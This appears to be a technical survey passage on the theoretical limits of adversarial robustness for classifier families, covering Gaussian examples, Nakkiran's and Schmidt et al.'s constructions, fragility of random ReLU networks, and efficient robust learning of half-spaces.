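Linear classifiers do badly when the classes have the same mean and differ only in spread. Take two equally common Gaussian classes in 100 dimensions, both centred at the origin, with standard deviations 1 and 2. A linear classifier uses only the input's projection onto one direction, where the classes form a narrow and a wide bell curve with the same centre. The best threshold is about 1.36, which still misclassifies 41.9% of inputs.

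The length of an input is much more informative. It is close to 10 in the narrow class and 20 in the wide one, with standard deviations of about 0.7 and 1.4. A classifier that compares the length with 14.3 makes almost no errors.

| Classifier | Risk | Adversarial risk, ε = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear classifier for each column | 41.9% | about 50% |
| Threshold on length at 14.3 | less than 0.01% | 0.9% |

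An adversary with a budget of 2.5 makes every linear classifier no better than guessing, but has little effect on the threshold on length. The family gap is therefore at least about 49 percentage points. A theorem that put the lowest adversarial risk of linear classifiers near 50% would be correct and almost exact, but it would overstate the difficulty of the task.

A nonlinear boundary doesn't guarantee robustness when the two classes have different spreads. Dobriban and colleagues describe earlier work on the most accurate classifier for two Gaussian classes of different shapes. If one class has almost no spread in some direction, nearly all its points lie close to that classifier's boundary, so a small push in that direction is enough to move one of them across it.

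The family gap can also depend on the budget. Dobriban and colleagues give an example with three Gaussian classes on a line, where the two outer classes each make up 35% of the data and the middle class makes up 30%. Suppose the means are −2, 0 and 2 and the standard deviation is 1. A classifier with one threshold can predict only two of the three labels, so it misclassifies every point in the remaining class, while a classifier with two thresholds can predict all three.

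| | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate with one threshold | 68.4% | 65.3% |
| Most accurate with two thresholds | 79.5% | 60.1% |

Without an adversary, the extra threshold raises accuracy by 11 points. At a budget of 0.5, the adversary can push so many inputs into or out of the middle region that it is better to drop the middle label. The larger family still contains the one-threshold classifiers, so its limit is also 65.3% and the family gap is zero. A larger family can therefore be more accurate on clean data without having a higher limit under attack.

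### Comparing published bounds

Three published bounds for CIFAR-10 seem to invite a ranking. All of them express distance as a fraction of the length of an image.

| | Linear theorem | Quadratic theorem | Generator theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published value | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| Data | Photographs of airplanes and automobiles | The same photographs | Generated images of ten classes |
| Information used | Class means | Average products of pixels | Smoothness of the generator |
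| Condition on the classifier | No errors | No errors, $K = 1$ | Equal shares for ten labels |
| Quantity bounded | Average distance | Average distance | Distance within which a quarter of images change label |

The numbers in the top row measure different quantities on different data, so they don't show that covering every classifier gives a bound almost nine times tighter than covering quadratic ones.

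A bound on the average distance can be converted into a bound on a percentile, with some loss of precision. If the average distance is at most ρ, at least a quarter of the images lie within $\tfrac43\rho$ of the boundary. The linear bound becomes 0.08 and the quadratic bound 1.16. A bound on this percentile alone can't be converted into a bound on the average, because the other three quarters of the images could be arbitrarily far away.

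The generator theorem gives a distance for every share of the images, so it also bounds the average distance. For ten equally common labels, a quarter of the latent vectors lie within 0.158 of another label. For two equally common labels, the bound on the average distance is 0.798, about five times as large. If the generator stretched distances by the same factor in both cases, the bound of 0.10 would become about 0.5. This conversion is rough because a generator of airplanes and automobiles would have its own smoothness, and the published estimate ignores some of the latent vectors with the greatest stretch. Removing the unnecessary factor of 2 lowers the quadratic bound from 0.87 to 0.44, so after both adjustments the quadratic bound is lower than the generator bound.

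The conditions on the classifier matter just as much. If the condition on the 2 × 2 line images is that each label covers half the images, rather than that the risk is zero, a linear classifier can use the score $x_1 - x_4$ to sort the images by whether the line includes the top-left pixel or the bottom-right one. It gets half the labels wrong, but its robustness is 0.707. The limit over all classifiers is still 0.714, so the family gap for linear classifiers falls from 0.614 to 0.007.

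Even theorems for classifiers of any form may not give directly comparable bounds. Dohmatob calls a bound classifier-dependent if it starts from the classifier's ordinary errors, as the concentration theorems do, and classifier-independent if it depends only on the problem. Bhagoji and colleagues make a similar distinction and add that the concentration bounds become informative only above a certain budget. A classifier-independent bound of 10% isn't necessarily looser than a classifier-dependent bound of 30% for classifiers with a 5% risk, because the 10% bound also covers classifiers that make no ordinary errors.

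Two bounds can be ranked only if they use the same data at the same scale, measure perturbation size and define a successful attack in the same way, and place the same conditions on the classifier. They must also limit the same quantity, such as the average distance or the adversarial risk at the same perturbation budget. It also matters whether each number is a proved bound or an estimate, since the generator figure depends on a search that may have missed where the generator stretches distances most.

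Two bounds with different conditions can sometimes be compared in one direction, if one condition implies the other. If two classes are equally common and a classifier has a risk of 5%, neither label can cover more than 55% of the data. The generator theorem then guarantees that a quarter of the latent vectors lie within 0.321 of the other label, compared with 0.319 for exactly equal shares. Its bound is therefore almost as tight for these accurate classifiers. A bound that requires low risk doesn't extend to every classifier with equal label shares, because such a classifier can have any risk from 0% to 100%.

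## What can a bound for one family show that a bound for all cannot?

A task can have a robust classifier that no method can learn from a realistic number of examples. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, describe an extreme case based on error-correcting codes, which are sets of strings that all differ from one another in many places. Some codes contain more than $2^{500}$ strings of 1,000 bits, any two of which differ in at least 100 places. Suppose a coin toss decides the label of each string. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest string in the code makes no errors even if an adversary flips up to 49 bits, so no valid bound for all classifiers can rule out robustness on this task. But the task can't be learned from a realistic number of examples, because the labels in a training set give no information about the labels of other strings.

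*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) makes a related objection to the generator theorem. The theorem's bound also applies to human vision, so it can't explain why people easily recognise many images that fool classifiers.

A bound for one family can help explain why training fails to find a robust classifier when one exists, because classifiers outside the family may do better. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) lists three possible reasons for this failure: the robust classifier may be more complex than an ordinary accurate one, need more examples to learn, or take more computation to find.

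### Robust classifiers that are more complex

Nakkiran constructs a task in which the label is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each coordinate of the input independently equals the label with probability 51% and its negative with probability 49%. A single coordinate barely helps predict the label, but the sum of 10,001 coordinates has the same sign as the label 97.7% of the time. The adversary can change each coordinate by up to 0.5.

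| Classifier | Risk | Adversarial risk, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of one coordinate | 49% | 49% |
| Sign of the sum of 5 coordinates | 48% | 80% |
| Sign of the sum of 101 coordinates | 42% | nearly 100% |
| Sign of the sum of 10,001 coordinates | 2.3% | nearly 100% |
| The same sum, after rounding each coordinate to 1 or −1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

For 10,001 coordinates, the label times the sum averages 200, with a standard deviation of 100. The adversary can change each coordinate by up to 0.5, which can lower this product by 5,000. Random noise in the same range mostly cancels out and raises the risk only to 2.7%. Rounding removes the adversary's changes, because a change of 0.5 can't alter the sign of a coordinate, but the rounding classifier isn't linear.

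Nakkiran proves that no linear classifier without an intercept can do what the rounding classifier does. If $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, the adversary can lower the label times the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. Its average without an attack is at most $0.02\,\|w\|_1$. To survive, the score must therefore exceed its average by at least $(\varepsilon - 0.02)\|w\|_1$, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of this to

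$$e^{-(\varepsilon - 0.02)^2/2}.$$

At ε = 0.5 this is 89%, so the adversarial risk is at least 11%. The single-coordinate rule has 49%, so the limit of the linear family lies somewhere between these values. (Nakkiran prints 0.01 instead of 0.02, but 0.51 − 0.49 is 0.02, and the theorem fails for budgets between the two.)

A second theorem covers classifiers that sum $k$ chosen coordinates. Their risk is at least $0.49^k$, so low risk requires many coordinates, but their accuracy under attack falls at least exponentially with $k$. The rounding classifier avoids this trade-off. Nakkiran concludes that the conflict between accuracy and robustness seen in practice may come from the structure of current classifiers rather than from the tasks.

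Rounding takes little computation, but robust classification in Nakkiran's other construction takes an infeasible amount. The input contains a string $z$ of random bits, and the label is $g(z)$, where $g$ is a function with no computational shortcut, such as a random table with one entry for every string. The input also has an extra coordinate that equals 0.1 when the label is 1 and 0 otherwise. An ordinary classifier can read the label from this coordinate and make no errors, but an adversary with a budget of 0.1 can set the coordinate to 0 every time. A robust classifier must therefore recover $z$ by rounding and compute $g(z)$. For 300 bits, the table has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ entries, so no feasible classifier does noticeably better than guessing under this attack.

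Nakkiran thinks such functions are unlikely to occur in nature and suggests replacing $g$ with a function that is hard only for the classifiers in use, such as neural networks of a certain size. The construction then bounds the robustness of networks of that size, but a larger network might be robust.

These examples show that complexity can be the obstacle, but not that it is for photographs. Experiments in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) provide some evidence that it is. More complex models tended to be more robust to four attacks that follow the gradient, the direction in which a score changes fastest. But simpler models could be more robust to Pixle, an attack that uses only the model's output scores. Part of the gain against the gradient attacks may therefore be an artefact, because a more complex function can have gradients that are harder to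 follow.

### Too few examples

Schmidt and colleagues study nearly the same kind of data, except that each coordinate $i$ has a sign $\theta_i$, either 1 or −1, that the learner isn't given. The coordinate equals the label times $\theta_i$ with probability $\tfrac12 + \tau$. Nakkiran's task is the case with $\tau = 0.01$ and every $\theta_i$ known to be 1.

A learner can use a single training example, multiplied by its label, as the weights of a linear classifier. With 10,000 coordinates and τ = 0.08, this classifier's risk is about 0.5%, but an adversary who can change each coordinate by 0.05 raises it to 99%. A linear classifier with the correct signs as weights would have almost no adversarial risk at this budget, so the linear family contains a robust classifier, but one example isn't enough to find it. If the learner thresholds every coordinate of a new input to 1 or −1 before applying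 the one-example weights, the adversarial risk stays at about 0.5% for every budget below 1.

No linear classifier is robust at budgets above 3τ (0.24 here), however many examples the learner has. So on the same data, a linear classifier can fail to be robust at a small budget because the learner has too few examples, and at a larger budget because it is linear.

Schmidt and colleagues compare this Bernoulli model with a Gaussian one, in which the classes have means θ and −θ, each of length $\sqrt d$, and a standard deviation of order $d^{1/4}$. The table gives the number of examples needed in $d$ dimensions, up to constant factors, with τ of order $d^{-1/4}$ in the Bernoulli model.

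| Data | Low risk | Low adversarial risk with a linear rule | Low adversarial risk with any rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ is enough | at least $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ |
| Bernoulli | 1 | at least $\varepsilon^2 d/\log d$, for ε below 3τ | 1, with thresholding |

In the second row, linear rules work only for budgets $\varepsilon$ of order $d^{-1/4}$. At such budgets, $\varepsilon^2 d$ is of order $\sqrt d$, so the factor $d$ in that row is not as bad as it looks next to $\sqrt d$.

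In the Gaussian model, changing the classifier's form cannot make up for having too few examples. After $n$ examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is an average of the examples, shrunk towards zero. If no coordinate of this estimate is larger than ε, the adversary can subtract the estimate from every input in the positive class and add it to every input in the negative class. The two classes then have the same distribution given the examples the learner has seen, so these two perturbations reduce every learning method to guessing.

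For example, let $d$ be 10,000, each coordinate of θ be ±1, the standard deviation be 6 and the budget be 0.25. The learner multiplies each example by its label, averages the results and uses that average as the weights of a linear classifier.

| Training examples | Risk | Adversarial risk, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 72% |
| 2 | 0.007% | 31% |
| 5 | below 0.001% | 0.6% |

Here $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ is about 6, in line with the table. The lower bound for all methods gives no information at this size, even for one example, and becomes useful only in far higher dimensions. It establishes how the required number of examples grows, but doesn't give a usable number for a real data set.

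Experiments with photographs also suggest that a lack of data limits robustness. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 until it fully fitted the training images, even under attack, but its robust accuracy on new images was only 47%. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy stopped improving with more data well before robust accuracy did. But a lack of data can't be the only obstacle, because in experiments by Bhagoji and colleagues, adversarial training at large Euclidean budgets failed even on the training images.

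Schmidt and colleagues also replaced the first layer of a network with fixed thresholding filters. On MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, this network needed far fewer examples to become robust. Even without adversarial training, it nearly matched the best robustness reported at the time for a budget of 0.1. On CIFAR-10, where pixel values are not close to binary, the filters made no significant difference. The original network could have learned the same filters, so using fixed filters made the family smaller. The most robust classifier in the larger family is at least as robust as any in the smaller one, but a learner with few examples may do better with the smaller family.

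### Networks with random weights

Some theorems identify families of neural networks in which almost every member is fragile. They assume random weights, which networks usually have before training. A linear score with random weights shows the basic effect. Its weight vector is nearly perpendicular to any given input $x$, so the distance to the boundary is typically about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$. For a 28 × 28 image scaled to length 28, this distance is about 1.

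*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves nearly the same result for ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The result requires a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. The proof scales the input to length $\sqrt d$.

1. The network's output is very likely no larger than about $\sqrt{\log d}$.
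2. At the input, the gradient has at least a certain constant length.
3. Moving the input by a distance of order $\sqrt{\log d}$ switches off too few units to make the gradient much shorter.
4. Following the gradient over such a distance therefore changes the output enough to reverse its sign.

A group led by Sébastien Bubeck showed the same effect in general two-layer ReLU networks. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended it to any fixed depth and a wide range of layer widths. The latest extension, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026), covers convolutional networks with smooth activation functions, which include smooth versions of ReLU but not ReLU itself.

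| Work | Random networks covered | Size of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected ReLU, each layer much narrower than the last | $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ times logarithmic factors |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected ReLU, fixed depth, no extremely narrow layer | $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ times a constant that grows with depth |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, fixed depth, smooth activations, little growth in width | $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ times a constant, if most input values are not near zero |

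For the convolutional networks, a single gradient step is enough with probability at least 95%. Daniely and Mehalel also report that Montanari and Wu removed the width condition for fully connected networks, and that a 2025 paper by Daniely had already covered convolutional networks, but with larger perturbations.

Daniely and Schacham emphasise that their theorem holds for every distribution of inputs, including those of tasks that have a robust classifier, so the fragility comes from the networks. But the theorems don't show that accurate networks are fragile, because a random network hasn't been trained on any task. The fragility also depends on depth. Bartlett and colleagues prove that when the number of layers grows fast enough with the input dimension, a random ReLU network can be nearly constant and so have no adversarial examples.

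Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks remain nearly linear after training. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to separate even from odd digits, using MNIST images scaled to length 28. For most of the 1,000 images they attacked, they found an adversarial perturbation a few units long. This is the same order of magnitude as the distance of 1 for random weights, but trained networks may be fragile for other reasons. Training is also more likely to produce some of the networks that fit the data than others, a tendency known as implicit bias. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) examines how this tendency affects generalisation and robustness in ReLU networks.

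### Finding a robust classifier efficiently

The fastest way to learn a family of robust classifiers may produce a fragile classifier. Lange and Vasilyan study this problem for half-spaces, with data from a Gaussian or similar bell-shaped distribution. The labels may be noisy or even arbitrary, and the learner's risk must be within δ of the best half-space's. The fastest known methods fit a polynomial to the labels and classify by its sign, so the resulting classifier need not be a half-space.

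Such a classifier can be very fragile. For example, a classifier that labels inputs by the sign of the product of 100 coordinates changes its label whenever one coordinate changes sign. With a Euclidean budget of 0.01, an adversary can change its label on 55% of Gaussian inputs, compared with 0.8% for a half-space whose boundary passes through the centre.

While fitting the polynomial, Lange and Vasilyan's algorithm limits how often random noise may change the label. It then relabels any point whose label would change under most small random perturbations. The resulting classifier's risk is within order δ of the best half-space's, and an adversary with budget ε can change its label on a share of inputs of order ε + δ.

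Robust half-spaces were already known to exist. The new result is that learning a robust classifier takes about as long as learning an ordinary one by polynomial regression. Both take on the order of $d^{1/\delta^2}$ steps, with logarithmic factors in the exponent. For δ = 0.1 and ten coordinates, that is roughly $10^{100}$ steps, so the algorithm is far from practical.

Lange and colleagues extend the result to a much larger family when the data are Gaussian. This family contains every classifier for which the share of inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of the boundary is at most $K\varepsilon$, for every $\varepsilon$. $K$ is a constant for half-spaces and balls, of order $\sqrt{\log m}$ for intersections of $m$ half-spaces, and of order $d^{1/4}$ for convex sets.

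The earlier relabelling step doesn't work for this family. If the correct classifier gives one label to a very thin band of inputs, most random perturbations leave the band, and relabelling would erase it. The new algorithm needs another way to limit how much a polynomial can vary within distance ε of an input. Finding the exact range is NP-hard in general, so the algorithm learns a polynomial $Q(x,a)$ with an extra coordinate $a$. It requires $Q$ to rise at least as fast with $a$ as it can change in any direction of $x$. Then

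$$Q(x,-\varepsilon) \le Q(y,0) \le Q(x,\varepsilon)$$

for every $y$ within distance ε of $x$. On the way from $(x,\varepsilon)$ to $(y,0)$, for example, the fall in $a$ lowers $Q$ by at least as much as the change in $x$ can raise it. The classifier uses $Q(x,0)$, and the two outer values limit what an adversary can do to it. The algorithm enforces the condition only approximately and then smooths the polynomial. (Lange and colleagues disclose that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, proposed the extra coordinate.)

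The resulting classifier has a risk within δ of the family's best, and the share of inputs within ε of its boundary is of order $K\varepsilon$. For Gaussian data, a learner can therefore keep the family's robustness, up to a constant factor, while giving up little accuracy. The running time is $d$ to a power of about $K^2/\delta^2 + K^4\varepsilon^2/\delta^4$, so the method is also far too slow for images.

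For other tasks, there may be no efficient way to learn a robust classifier. Nakkiran cites Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn, who constructed a task on which no algorithm can do this in polynomial time, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

### How much more data can help

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, separate the cost of having too few examples from the cost that would remain with unlimited data. They compare the adversarial risk of the best learning method with the lowest possible ordinary risk. The theorem is a worst case over distributions in which the probability of each label varies smoothly and few inputs have almost evenly split labels. In one of their one-dimensional examples, the gap after $n$ examples is of order

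$$n^{-1/2} + \varepsilon^{3/4}.$$

The first term disappears as $n$ grows, while the second remains even if the learner knows the distribution exactly. For ε = 0.01, the two terms are equal at about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants. Adding many more examples beyond that would help little.

The second term arises where the more probable label changes over a short stretch of inputs of length $h$. Ignoring the change adds about $h^2$ to a classifier's risk. Following it creates new boundaries, near which an adversary can cause errors on a stretch of length about $\varepsilon$. Ignoring the change is therefore better when $h$ is below about $\sqrt\varepsilon$, for much the same reason that an optimally robust boundary cuts across corners.

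A learner that must reach the best ordinary accuracy does worse under attack. In the same example with $\varepsilon = n^{-1/2}$, the gap is of order $n^{-1/3}$ instead of $n^{-3/8}$. For 10,000 examples, again ignoring constants, that is 0.046 instead of 0.032. This trade-off holds for every classifier, so allowing a richer family can't remove it, whereas Nakkiran's trade-off disappears when the classifier may round its inputs.

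The rates are most useful in low dimensions. On breast cancer data with 569 cases and three measurements, Zhang and colleagues' classifier had an average error of 6.4% across 17 budgets from 0 to 0.08, compared with 6.8% for the better of two adversarially trained networks. But with 784 coordinates and the same smoothness as in the one-dimensional example, halving the first term would take more than $10^{157}$ times as many examples. Since people do solve learning problems with images, those problems must have far more structure than these assumptions capture.

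### Escaping the limit of a family

A limit on one family can't show that a task is inherently fragile, because a different family may contain a robust classifier. In Nakkiran's first task, rounding the inputs lowers the adversarial risk from nearly 100% to 2.3%. Lange and colleagues cite a result by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro about learning families of limited complexity (finite VC dimension) robustly. A learner that may return any classifier succeeds, but one that must return a classifier from the family can fail.

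Other limits are harder to escape. In Nakkiran's second task, a robust classifier needs an infeasible amount of computation. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, changing the form of the classifier doesn't help a learner with too few examples. This limit holds for all learning methods, but it depends on what the learner knows. Someone who already knew the class means could write down a robust linear classifier without any examples.

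The proof of a bound for one family can also suggest which part of a classifier to change. Linear classifiers fail on Nakkiran's first task because thousands of small changes to the input add up in the score. Rounding before the sum removes each change. The same idea made networks more robust on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10, so whether such a remedy works also depends on the data.
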